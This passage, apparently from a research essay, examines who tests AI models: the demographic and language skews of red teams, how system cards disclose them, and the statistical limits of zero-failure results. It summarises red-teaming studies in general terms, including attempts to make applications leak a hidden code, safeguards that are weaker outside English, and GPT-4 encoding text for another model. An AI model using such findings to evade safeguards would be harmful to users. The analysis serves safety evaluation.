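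Anthropic did publish counts of people for one part of the evaluation, a trial of difficult scientific tasks. Of the 16 people who worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. For a scenario about rare-earth metals, 14 of 16 said the same. Readers need the counts to interpret these results. But like OpenAI's early-access partners, these people were using the model, not attacking it.

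### Where the admissions appeared

Four documents from three developers contain a clear admission that the people who tested or rated their models were unrepresentative.

| Developer | Document | Kind of document | What the developer admitted | Figures for the skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, 2022 | Research paper | Crowdworkers might not reflect users, with too many aged 25 to 34 | Yes |
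| Anthropic | Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Research paper | Crowdworkers might not represent the US population, with too many graduates | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 2023 | System card | Testers mostly had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and to universities or industry | No |
| Anthropic | Post on red teaming, 2024 | Blog post | Most testing was in English and from a US perspective | No |

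Only OpenAI made its admission in a system card. The company deserves credit for that, because a hospital deciding whether to buy a model is more likely to read the card than a research paper or an old blog post. Google and Anthropic gave better information, but in places where fewer customers would find it.

The two research papers are also the only ones of the four with figures. Researchers who hire crowdworkers often survey them and can publish the results in an appendix. Publishing survey results for fifty experts is more delicate, particularly when the developer thanks most of them by name, because a table might reveal one person's religion or disability. That is a fair reason to leave out some traits, but not the number who lived in the US, which would identify nobody in a group of that size.

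Even in research, very few reports on red teaming document the demographics of the people involved, according to *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study whose own participants all lived in the US.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outside pressure could make up for developers' reluctance. Researchers at Stanford University publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives developers a point for each kind of information they disclose. Its report on GPT-4, *OpenAI* (2024), includes several points about the people who help make a model.

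| Indicator | What earns the point | Mentions red teaming | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data creators | Some description of the people who created the data | No | 0 |
| Employment of data labourers | The organisation that employs them | No | 0 |
| Geographic distribution of data labourers | A reasonable attempt to show which countries they work in | No | 0 |
| Wages | What they earn | Yes | 0 |
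| Labour protections | How the developer protects them from harm | Yes | 1 |

The geographic indicator comes closest to requiring developers to disclose the makeup of their tester groups. It covers the "geographic distribution of labor at the country-level" for people who collect, annotate, clean or validate data. It is unclear whether that includes red teamers. The indicators on wages and labour protections expressly include "red teaming data used to control the model", but the geographic one does not.

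OpenAI added prompts written by its red teamers to the data that taught GPT-4 what to refuse, so those testers produced training data. A tester whose findings only informed the system card might not count as a data worker. The index recorded the geography of GPT-4's data workers as not disclosed, even though OpenAI had admitted that its testers mostly had ties to a few countries. The researchers may have decided that red teamers were outside the indicator, or that "ties" was too vague to earn the point.

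If the standard were applied to red teams, Anthropic's 2022 paper would pass because it states that all 324 crowdworkers were based in the US. OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-4o probably would not, because it gives a total of 29 countries without naming them.

Anthropic would earn that point even if all its testers came from one country, because the index, like the five levels, rewards disclosure rather than balance. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but it gives a developer that wants a good score a reason to publish where its testers live, not to recruit more widely.

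For its indicator on data creators, the index gives the share who are Black, European, native English speakers or professional artists as examples of what a developer might report. Almost the same list would suit red teamers.

### Legal requirements

The reports required by California's SB 53 come closest to the fourth level of disclosure. They must cover supported languages and, for the largest developers, third-party evaluators. The requirements don't cover where the evaluators live or what languages they work in. A reader in Nairobi who saw both Swahili and METR in such a report might wrongly conclude that METR had tested the model in Swahili.

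In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic refers readers to its Frontier Compliance Framework for how it meets this law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says the framework covers how it assesses and reduces "systemic risk", meaning the largest dangers, across a set of risk categories. A company that organises its compliance by category will naturally look for an expert in each one. That may be part of the reason why the named outside testers of recent models so often work on hacking or the automation of AI research, and why they are unlikely to see something like a notice from a landlord in Mumbai.

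In its 2024 post, Anthropic also made five recommendations to policymakers, including funding for technical standards on red teaming and a certification process for organisations that do it. None would require developers to publish who their testers were, although Anthropic admitted in the same post that most of its testing took an American perspective. Either standards or certification could easily include such a requirement. For example, certified organisations might have to state how many people tested each model, which countries they live in and which languages they used.

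## What testers from outside the usual group have found

Publishing where testers live is worthwhile only if testers from other places would find something different. Several studies since 2023 have recorded who their testers were, but discussions of such studies often treat three separate results as one. Testers with different backgrounds may try different prompts and so find different failures. They may also disagree about whether the same answer is harmful. And a model may behave worse in some languages, regardless of who tests it.

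Roya Pakzad found that GPT-4 made things up more often in Farsi, which any Farsi speaker could have checked. Boru Gollo said the model acted like a white person, a judgement that readers from other backgrounds might not share.

### What testers look for

*Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a public exercise for testing image generators, which Google Research organised with several universities and the AI company Cohere. Volunteers typed a prompt that looked harmless and saw up to 12 images from several models. If they thought an image was unsafe, they submitted it and answered four questions, including what harm it showed.

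The first round, from July to October 2023, brought in about 1,500 submissions. More than 70 per cent of the participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. Google aimed the second round at Sub-Saharan Africa. Its staff spoke at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, held online sessions and organised an event in Lagos. Of the 111 participants, 83 came from 14 countries in the region, compared with one African on GPT-4's red team.

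With different participants, more of the prompts mentioned ethnic groups such as the Yoruba, the Igbo and the Ga, and some mixed English with local words such as "mahadum", Igbo for university. Aroyo and Smith-Loud say the round helped Google identify and reduce harms triggered by terms specific to the region, but they give no count of those harms.

Even so, nearly all of the work was in English. Only 127 of the 3,716 prompts, about 3 per cent, used African languages, although the organisers had set a theme that encouraged people to write in their native language. Counting the languages these testers spoke would not have shown how rarely they used African languages in their prompts.

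The two rounds are not a controlled comparison. The organisers added themes and rewards in the second round, and one theme was stereotypes, so the prompts partly reflect what the organisers asked for. Developer conferences also attract programmers, so the new participants may have differed from the earlier ones more in country than in profession. Because volunteers submitted only images they considered unsafe, the submissions can't show how often the models failed.

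A challenge in Singapore in November 2024 shows more clearly how local testers change the list of risks. The organisers were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that had worked with Anthropic on testing in four languages, and Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the testers were 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They tested a Claude 3.5 model, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model from AI Singapore. The organisers hid the models' names and told the testers to behave like ordinary users, to learn how often cultural bias appears in everyday use.

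Before the testing, the organisers showed the experts nine kinds of bias, based partly on an American benchmark, and asked which mattered most in their countries. The Indian experts ranked caste first, although it wasn't on the list. The South Koreans added physical appearance, and the Vietnamese raised prejudice against young people, since older people command more respect in Vietnam. One Indian example was the belief that household help should not use the lifts in residential complexes. This resembles the vegetarians-only notice for a Mumbai apartment block, and it came up because the organisers consulted Indian experts before choosing what to test.

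Local experts have blind spots too, so a developer that replaced an American team with an Asian one would close some gaps and open others. None of the nine countries put disability or sexual orientation among its three priorities, and the challenge had no category for either, apart from an open one for problems unique to a country. Maarten Sap's attempt to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy would not have clearly fit any category.

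A tester from Singapore asked for a dialogue between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with a suitable name for each. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which the tester flagged as a racial stereotype about vice. The prompt doesn't mention race, and the dialogue shows the three men regretting their crimes, so a reader without the local knowledge to place the names would miss the stereotype.

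The testers flagged 2,209 answers over the two sessions, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. In 86.1 per cent of the accepted cases, the testers needed only one prompt. Some of those prompts hardly resembled everyday use, though. One tester begged a model to say, without explanation, whether a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang was the prettiest, and the model chose Seoul.

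IMDA did not give the same models to a team from the US or the UK, so the challenge can't show what such a team would have missed. The Asian testers also differed from the usual group mainly in where they came from. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six from Japan belonged to two universities, a research centre for language models, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the Japan Deep Learning Association. Their backgrounds were similar to those of OpenAI's own testers, who OpenAI admitted leaned towards higher education and industry.

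Testers with similar levels of education can also differ in ways that matter. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for regional colleges. In OpenAI's terms, all 20 would count as people with higher education, but professors from leading universities in Seoul would see this prejudice very differently.

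Each tester spent about 45 minutes trying to get ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Several based their prompts on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the model to imagine how such a parent would talk after interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate. The testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear.

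Many of the testers believed that outsiders couldn't have asked such pointed questions. That is plausible, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. Kim and colleagues call for a direct comparison.

*STAR*, a 2024 Google DeepMind study, made that comparison, though for logistical reasons the researchers recruited only people living in the US. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations in English with a proprietary model. For each conversation, the researchers generated separate instructions that named a rule to break, how aggressively to try and what kind of user to imitate. The tester then chose a topic. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of the attacks on it, and other people made the rest.

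Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 29 per cent for outsiders. They got it to break any rule, assigned or not, in 41 per cent of attempts, compared with 35 per cent for outsiders. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

This result counts against the simple claim that people are better at exposing prejudice against their own group. But the instructions had already specified the rule and the group, and choosing those was the decision that changed most in Singapore when local experts made it. Success rates also don't show whether the testers found the same things, since two people could each succeed three times in ten with entirely different stereotypes.

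Instructions may influence what testers find as much as their backgrounds do. *STAR* sorts samples of conversations from four sources into 20 topics: its own data, Anthropic's crowdworker attacks from 2022, the 2023 DEF CON exercise, and conversations flagged by real users. *STAR*'s testers had mostly covered race and gender, as instructed. Anthropic's had mostly asked for help with malicious acts, and many at DEF CON had tried to get passwords and personal data.

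None of the three exercises closely resembled the users' complaints. Advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of the flagged conversations but at most 1.3 per cent of any red team's. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models, but the large gap suggests that changing the testers alone would not bring red teaming close to ordinary use.

### How testers judge the same output

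*STAR* gives much stronger evidence that people's backgrounds affect their judgements. The researchers asked 286 people to rate conversations. They normally gave an attack on a particular group to raters from that group, but also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. The table gives the share of conversations in which raters thought the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

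| Rule | Raters from the targeted group | Other raters | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Probably not |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | Yes |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | Probably not |

The difference for hate speech is the most reliable of the three. The combined figure for outsiders is lower than their figure for either rule, which is impossible for an average, and the paper's text gives it as 30 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had raters from both groups, so the two groups mostly rated different conversations, and the comparison depends on those conversations being similar.

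The researchers also read a sample of the raters' written explanations. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often blamed the model for not challenging a user's offensive remark, and more often excused an answer because it came with a disclaimer. A developer that used only outsiders would therefore get a different list of failures.

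Flattering stereotypes were also common in Singapore, where models often gave biased answers when asked which city was richest or which province had the prettiest people. If outsiders tend not to flag such answers, a developer's bias figures may look better than they should.

The *STAR* team was more varied than Anthropic's in 2022. Of its participants, 12.8 per cent were Hispanic and 24.3 per cent were Black, but only 1.3 per cent (about four people) were Muslim and 1.0 per cent (about three) were Hindu. The researchers suggest that others could adapt their instructions by replacing "race" with "caste". That would be easy, but a developer would also need raters who know how caste works, and three American Hindus might be too few.

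It is unknown whether raters in different countries would differ by more than the nine points *STAR* found for hate speech. The Nibbler round in Africa offers only an anecdote. Some participants thought a harmless-looking picture of a cat's eye could be unsafe because people in their area associate cats with witchcraft and the picture might frighten children. Aroyo and Smith-Loud cite this as an example of how ideas of safety vary. It also shows that wider recruitment can leave the developer with a difficult decision, since blocking cats' eyes for everyone would be absurd but ignoring the objection would make it pointless to have asked.

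*STAR* had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. When the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave a verdict. The researchers found that these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of simply picking a side. Overall agreement was still modest, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some raters disagreed about the instructions rather than the harm, for example about whether a fictional story could promote a stereotype.

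Testers who belong to the targeted group can also be unsure of their judgements. Some of the South Korean testers were hurt by answers that cited statistics about their universities, but made themselves rate those answers as safe because they seemed factual. Others began to wonder whether most people secretly agreed with the model. The testers were more confident about answers that treated discrimination as a fact of life for the victim to overcome. They consistently called these harmful, though an outsider might well have found the same advice encouraging.

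### What the work costs the testers

Developers that want such judgements have to ask people to provoke insults against themselves. Kim and colleagues measured the psychological effects with questionnaires before and after the task.

Distress and negative feelings rose sharply. The testers also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group's standing, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that led the researchers to recommend further support. Even so, 14 said 45 minutes had been too short, and many were glad to turn a painful experience into something useful. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from attacks on the testers' own identity and how much from reading offensive text.

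As a precaution, the researchers screened applicants for signs of trauma and turned away seven who showed them. That was right, but it may have excluded some of the people with the worst experiences of discrimination. Any responsible developer would face the same trade-off.

Pay can narrow the group of testers further. The South Korean testers received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, while most of the GPT-4 testers interviewed by the *Financial Times* earned about $100 an hour. If a developer pays extra for doctorates but not for experience of discrimination, it will find it easier to recruit people with doctorates than people who have experienced discrimination.

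### How models behave in different languages

To measure how language affects a model's behaviour, a study should change only the language. The 2024 Singapore challenge partly did this by having the same people test for the same kinds of bias in English and in a language of their region, such as Thai or Korean. The table shows the share of flagged answers that annotators agreed were biased.

| Type of bias | English | Regional languages |
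|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geographical or national | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Socio-economic | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Unique to a country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All types | 49.2% | 67.2% |

The table does not show how many prompts testers tried for each answer they flagged, so its figures are not failure rates. IMDA describes the results as indicative and acknowledges that they depended partly on how well the testers knew each language.

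The annotators changed along with the language, which could explain part of the 18-point gap. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in that country's language. *STAR* suggests that changing annotators can affect the scores. The gap was widest for problems unique to a country, which a Singaporean official would be most likely to miss, although that category had only 198 flagged answers. The testers may also have improved with practice, since, according to the University of Tokyo, they worked in English for two hours before switching.

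Some of the gap is probably real. IMDA found that in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi, the models did significantly worse than in English. Practice should have raised the figures for those two languages as well. Mandarin and Hindi also have far more speakers than the others, so the models had probably seen more text in them.

Summaries of the challenge tend to leave out these doubts. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives* (2025) describes the biases as "particularly prominent in non-English languages", as if the challenge had measured only the models.

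Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, was better designed for comparing languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 testers from 14 countries, with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. They tried to get simulated applications to leak a hidden code, which mainly tested privacy rather than bias. Each tester had the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. Because a tester either found the code or didn't, nobody had to judge whether an answer was offensive.

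IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated how often each succeeded. Three types succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. The gap was about 31 percentage points for one type (52.5 per cent against 21.6 in English), 11 points for another and one point for the third. Attacks that relied on social and cultural pressure succeeded more often in English (37.6 per cent of attempts) than in regional languages (26.3 per cent). In these tests, safeguards were therefore weaker outside English on average, but not against every type of attack.

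The regional figures are averages across countries, so they don't show whether Khmer was worse than Chinese. An approach that worked quickly in Vietnamese did not work as well in Malay, which is some evidence that the differences between regional languages matter. A developer that tests in Vietnamese can't assume that the results hold for the rest of South-East Asia.

The applications ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters each, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION based on it. Neither is a frontier model, so these figures can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude. The figures also cover only data leaks. A model that protects a password equally well in English and Burmese could still write hate speech more readily in Burmese.

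Fixed sets of questions are another way to separate a model's behavior from the tester's influence, because every new model can be given the same questions, whoever runs the test. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduces one such set, SGToxicGuard, which covers Singapore's languages and tests how models handle toxic material when conversing, answering questions and composing text. The people who wrote the questions decided what counts as toxic in Singapore, so their backgrounds still matter.

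### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly tests the problem that OpenAI admitted in 2023. A direct test would require academic and non-academic teams to test the same frontier model with the same instructions, hours and pay. *STAR* came closest in method, but it compared members of targeted groups with people outside those groups, and its published participant data cover ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability but not education. The Singapore challenges relied on experts, and the South Korean study relied on students and graduates.

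A developer could recruit two teams, one the way OpenAI did for GPT-4 and the other from people such as tenants, market traders and carers. Half of each team could live outside the US, Canada and the UK, to separate the effect of education from that of country. Each team should choose its own topics, because *STAR* shows that there may be little left to compare when the instructions set them. A mixed panel could then rate every finding without knowing which team produced it.

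The overlap between the two lists of failures would be the useful result. If the academics found nearly everything the others did, OpenAI's admission would matter less than it seems to, but if they missed a third of it, readers would finally have a figure for how much goes undetected because of the skew. *STAR* took 3,236 hours of its participants' time, including the rating, which is less than OpenAI reported for red teaming GPT-5, so a large developer could make this comparison.

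## How far to discount a claim of broad testing

Until a developer runs such a comparison, nobody can say what share of failures goes unnoticed because of who the testers were. A reader therefore can't take a fixed percentage off a claim of broad testing, but can narrow the claim to what the developer tested. The procedure has four steps and works on any system card:

1. State the coverage claim, meaning what the developer says or implies about the range of risks, users or languages that testing reached.
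2. Find which testers and which languages support that claim.
3. Decide whether that kind of harm depends on culture or language.
4. Narrow the claim to what those testers tried in those languages.

### Reading an invented card

Suppose a developer reports in the overview of a system card that an international team of 80 outside experts tried 10,000 prompts in eleven languages and found no failures. Many readers will get the impression that the model is safe for speakers of all eleven languages, though the developer hasn't written that. Readers can check that impression more easily if they write it out as a full sentence, because they then have to name the harm and the users.

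The evidence may appear far from the claim, as it did in the GPT-4 card. In the invented card, an appendix shows that 65 of the 80 testers lived in the US, Canada or the UK, and that 70 had doctorates. Of the 10,000 prompts, 9,700 were in English and 30 were in each of the ten other languages. Real cards rarely give this much detail. A reader who finds only totals should assume little about how the testers were spread, because most of a team can come from one country even when the card lists many.

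Different teams of testers look for different things. Feffer and Sinha examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Crowds with little time kept to subjects where attacks easily succeeded, and may have left harder ones untouched. Experts and academics chose other risks and explored them in more detail. Feffer and Sinha concluded that a team's makeup, time and tools can bias both the risks it investigates and what it finds. They could not say what mix of experts and other people would be best. None of the six exercises gave a crowd open-ended instructions and generous resources, which might have avoided some of these problems.

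A distinction from Feffer and Sinha also helps with the third step. They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, as with leaks of private data, and "dissentive" if they don't, as with hate speech. But this doesn't quite separate the risks that vary by culture from those that don't. They count bomb-making instructions as dissentive, partly because similar information is easy to find elsewhere, and people within one country can disagree about that. Almost everyone objects to phishing, yet a convincing phishing email in Jakarta differs from one in San Francisco.

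It is better to consider each harm separately. The testers' countries hardly matter if well-informed people from different countries would agree on whether an answer is harmful, and if a tester could provoke that answer without local knowledge or another language.

### Ten thousand prompts without a failure

Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a series of patients without complications does not mean the operation has no risk. They recommended the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk at about 3/n after n cases without a complication.

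The rule comes from the chance that n independent prompts all pass, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a model fails on a share p of prompts. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/n when n is large.

| Prompts in the invented card | Number | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
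| English | 9,700 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Ten other languages together | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Each other language | 30 | 0 | 10% |

The overall bound is almost entirely a result about English. For Hindi, if that is one of the ten, the bound is more than 300 times as high. (Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. The exact figure for 30 is 9.5 per cent, so the rule still works well enough here.)

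A bound of 10 per cent means that the model could fail on as many as a tenth of Hindi prompts, though it may never fail. Thirty prompts are too few to distinguish a very good model from a mediocre one, since a model that failed on 5 per cent of Hindi prompts would still pass all 30 about one time in five. The bound of 1 per cent for the ten languages together applies to their average, so one language could still have a failure rate close to 10 per cent. A reader who wants to be 95 per cent confident about all ten languages at once needs a bound of about 16 per cent for each.

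Calculating a separate bound for each language has a precedent in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of how specialists assess drug side effects, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, such as those of one age or gender.

The headline figure also depends on who uses the model. In the invented card, 3 per cent of the prompts were in languages other than English. If 40 per cent of real use were split equally among those ten languages, the upper bound for all use would be about 0.4 per cent, more than ten times the headline figure.

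The developer could have done much better with the same number of prompts. If it had used 7,000 in English and 300 in each other language, the bound would have risen only from 0.03 to 0.04 per cent for English and fallen from 10 to 1 per cent for each of the others. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 prompts have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a hundred prompts. For one that occurs once in a thousand, it takes about 3,000. So 300 prompts per language would be a sensible minimum for common failures such as stereotypes, but far too few for rare ones.

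### Why these bounds are only illustrative

The rule of three assumes that each prompt is an independent random draw from the situations the reader cares about. Red teamers instead choose prompts by looking for weaknesses, following hunches and returning to whatever worked last time. Their prompts are mostly more hostile than what ordinary users type, so the failure rate in everyday use could be far below the bound. It could also be far above the bound if users often raise a subject that no tester tried.

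Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, shows that a test without failures sets no upper limit on failures in real use unless something connects the two. All the failures could involve requests that the tests almost never include but users make constantly. For example, if the 30 Hindi prompts were all about explosives, they would provide no evidence about caste. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. This shows that the prompts don't represent ordinary use, though Kaur acknowledges that it doesn't show how well they represent real attackers.

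More prompts of the same kind would not solve this. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, explains that a larger sample only makes the result more precise for the kind of test that produced it. To extend the result to other users, an auditor needs an argument that connects the test to them. A developer could supply such an argument for some harms. For example, if it translated several hundred requests for weapons instructions into Hindi and the model refused them as often as in English, a reader would have some reason to extend the English result on weapons to Hindi.

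Red-team prompts also tend to resemble one another. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a researcher who had used BeaverTails, a popular dataset of harmful questions, complained that most of its more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings rather than distinct acts. Ten versions of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions, and Kaur describes a standard correction. If the 30 Hindi prompts came in groups of ten similar prompts, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide as much evidence as about 16 independent prompts, and the bound would roughly double. When a tester adapts each message to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole conversation as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages.

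A failure also has to be detected before it can be counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report lists zero harmful events. The same question applies to AI. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harm on the same answers from two models. The choice of method and threshold changed how many attacks counted as successful and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. All the prompts were in English, where judging should be easiest. If the software that graded the Hausa answers in the invented card recognised only the kinds of insult common in English, it might have reported zero failures only because it missed them.

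Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why a confidence interval can't correct such errors. An estimated success rate depends on which attacks the testers had in mind and what they counted as success. An interval describes the error from trying a limited number of prompts, not the error from a poor definition or a biased judge. The bounds for the invented card still show how much less the model was tested in Hindi than in English, but neither figure is a forecast of how often the model will fail.

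### Three claims from the same testers

Suppose the invented card contains three specific claims, and the same 80 testers, mostly with doctorates and mostly living in three Western countries, worked on all of them. Some of the claims would deserve a much larger discount than others.

| Claim | Discount for Western skew | Discount for academic skew | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent | Small | Moderate | It refused when experts asked in English |
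| The model does not produce ethnic stereotypes | Very large | Large | It avoided stereotypes that highly educated people in three countries recognise |
| The model does not help to spread election misinformation | Very large for other countries, small for the three | Moderate | It refused the falsehoods that testers tried about elections in those three countries |

Judging an answer about nerve agents takes training in chemistry, not local knowledge. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, one researcher cited instructions for making poison gas as something that machines can't judge reliably and professionals must. Another pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no danger. The testers' doctorates are a strength in judging such answers.

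The remaining doubt about the testers' countries concerns language. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, most types of attack on hidden data succeeded more often in regional languages, so a request that fails in English may succeed in Burmese. A reader should limit the claim to English unless the developer tested refusals in other languages. Bilingual chemists in Boston or a translation program could do that testing.

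A doctorate may make a tester worse at writing prompts. A professor of chemistry tends to use precise names for compounds and reactions, which safeguards may easily recognise. Someone who learned chemistry in an illegal drug laboratory might use slang and brand names or describe the equipment at hand. A professor might also dismiss an answer as textbook knowledge when it contains the one step a novice was missing. Recruiting chemists from thirty countries would remove the Western skew but leave both gaps. These gaps are plausible but unproven, and a developer could check for them with little effort by asking a few laboratory technicians and untrained people to write prompts, then having chemists grade the answers.

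The claim about stereotypes deserves by far the largest discount, because culture affects both what testers ask and how they judge the answers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* describes a team that built a dataset on social stigma by asking people for examples and reviewing papers, then keeping only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. That is a sensible way to test a product for Americans, but a model could pass the test and still insult Dalits in every answer about them. A claim that the model "does not produce stereotypes" would hide this.

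In tests for stereotypes, an academic skew among the testers matters as well as a Western one. A team of professors from thirty countries would know many more ethnic stereotypes than the invented team, but might miss those that people meet mainly when looking for a room to rent or a cleaning job. Education can also help testers, since some stereotypes are about education itself. South Korean graduates, for example, tested models for prejudice against regional universities.

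Unlike stereotypes, many claims about elections are plainly true or false. Anyone with the official calendar can check whether a model gave the wrong date for a vote. It is harder to know which falsehoods would do damage. Kenyan polling stations record their presidential results on a sheet called Form 34A, and a rumour about forged copies could cause serious unrest there. Few testers in Ohio would think to ask a model for such a rumour. In the appendix to OpenAI's white paper, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers ask how a model might help with campaign materials, targeting voters and forecasting public opinion. That question is a good start because these activities are common to many countries, but testers still have to supply the local rumours themselves.

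A reader should discount a claim of broad testing country by country, since it may hold up well for the US and be almost worthless for Kenya. The claim also goes out of date, because testers in 2026 cannot try rumours about a candidate who enters politics in 2028. The skew towards academic testers has some effect too, because people who write for a living may ask the model for false news articles but overlook the script for a voice message that a neighbour might forward.

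### What automated tests inherit

Automation widens test coverage in some ways, and a developer could argue that the makeup of a small human team no longer matters much because programs now generate far more prompts than people could write. A program can put the same request to a model in fifty languages overnight, which can reveal real differences. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would harm the eyes. In English the model answered harshly and sarcastically that it would, while in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

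But people choose what the program starts from, as OpenAI's red teamers did when their prompts became the seeds of its automated evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers discovered GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text using variants of Base64, a common encoding. OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could disguise a text so that another could read it. This valuable result came from testers who knew about encodings. If no tester mentions caste, no one has the same reason to build an evaluation of it.

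Academics also helped to produce 73 of the 107 datasets and repositories listed in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, including 39 on their own. When a developer adds public datasets to its own tests, it may therefore be adding more work by academics to tests that academics also produced.

Ten of the 22 interviewees had reused existing datasets, usually adopting their definitions of harm along with the prompts. One used mostly prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another used OpenAI's moderation tool to find hostile prompts in conversations, then kept those whose answers a second classifier, Llama Guard, rated as harmful. Such a filter would probably discard the notice about vegetarian tenants in Mumbai because it looks polite, and everyone who later used the filtered set would then be testing without it. *What Counts as Attack Success?*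 found the same habit in 76 papers on red teaming, which often took their criteria for success from earlier datasets, classifiers or instructions to a judging model instead of stating them.

None of the 22 interviewees reported working on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science, although several said such help would be useful. A linguist or a housing lawyer could widen an automated test considerably by writing a few dozen seeds.

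Automated tests should therefore reduce the discount most for the nerve agent claim, where the harm is the same in every language and a chemist can check the answers, and least for stereotypes, where both the seeds and the grading depend on local knowledge. A reader should find out who wrote the seeds and who checked the grading before accepting a large number of automated prompts as evidence of breadth.

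### What monitoring can catch

Developers can also point out that they watch for problems after release, when people from every country use the model. Ahmad and colleagues list testing of released systems among their options, and note that it shows the safeguards as users encounter them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. Monitoring is therefore necessary however well a developer recruits testers, but the finding also means that the people whom testers overlooked may be the first to be harmed.

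Monitoring works best when the person harmed is the one using the model. A Farsi speaker who gets an invented date may complain. A landlord who asks for a vegetarians-only notice and gets one has no reason to, and the family that never gets to see the flat won't know that a chatbot wrote the notice. An automated monitor could flag the conversation, but only if someone had trained it to detect rules that exclude tenants in this way.

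A low number of complaints is also poor evidence of how often failures occur. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Developers should be equally careful, especially about places where few users know how to report a problem or can do so in their own language.

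Monitoring comes too late to replace testing for the nerve agent claim, since a single success could be a catastrophe. It can be more useful for stereotypes, because a developer can learn from early complaints and correct the model. But a card published at launch describes the model before any such complaints or corrections. Monitoring can justify a smaller discount in a later update to the card, if the developer reports what it found and in which languages.

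### Admitting skew and staying silent

Readers should not discount a claim of broad testing more when the system card admits that its testers were a skewed group than when it says nothing about them. Suppose two developers hire the same 80 people for the same work, and only one discloses that 65 of them lived in three countries. The testing is equally good in both cases, so a reader who trusts the silent developer more rewards it for withholding information.

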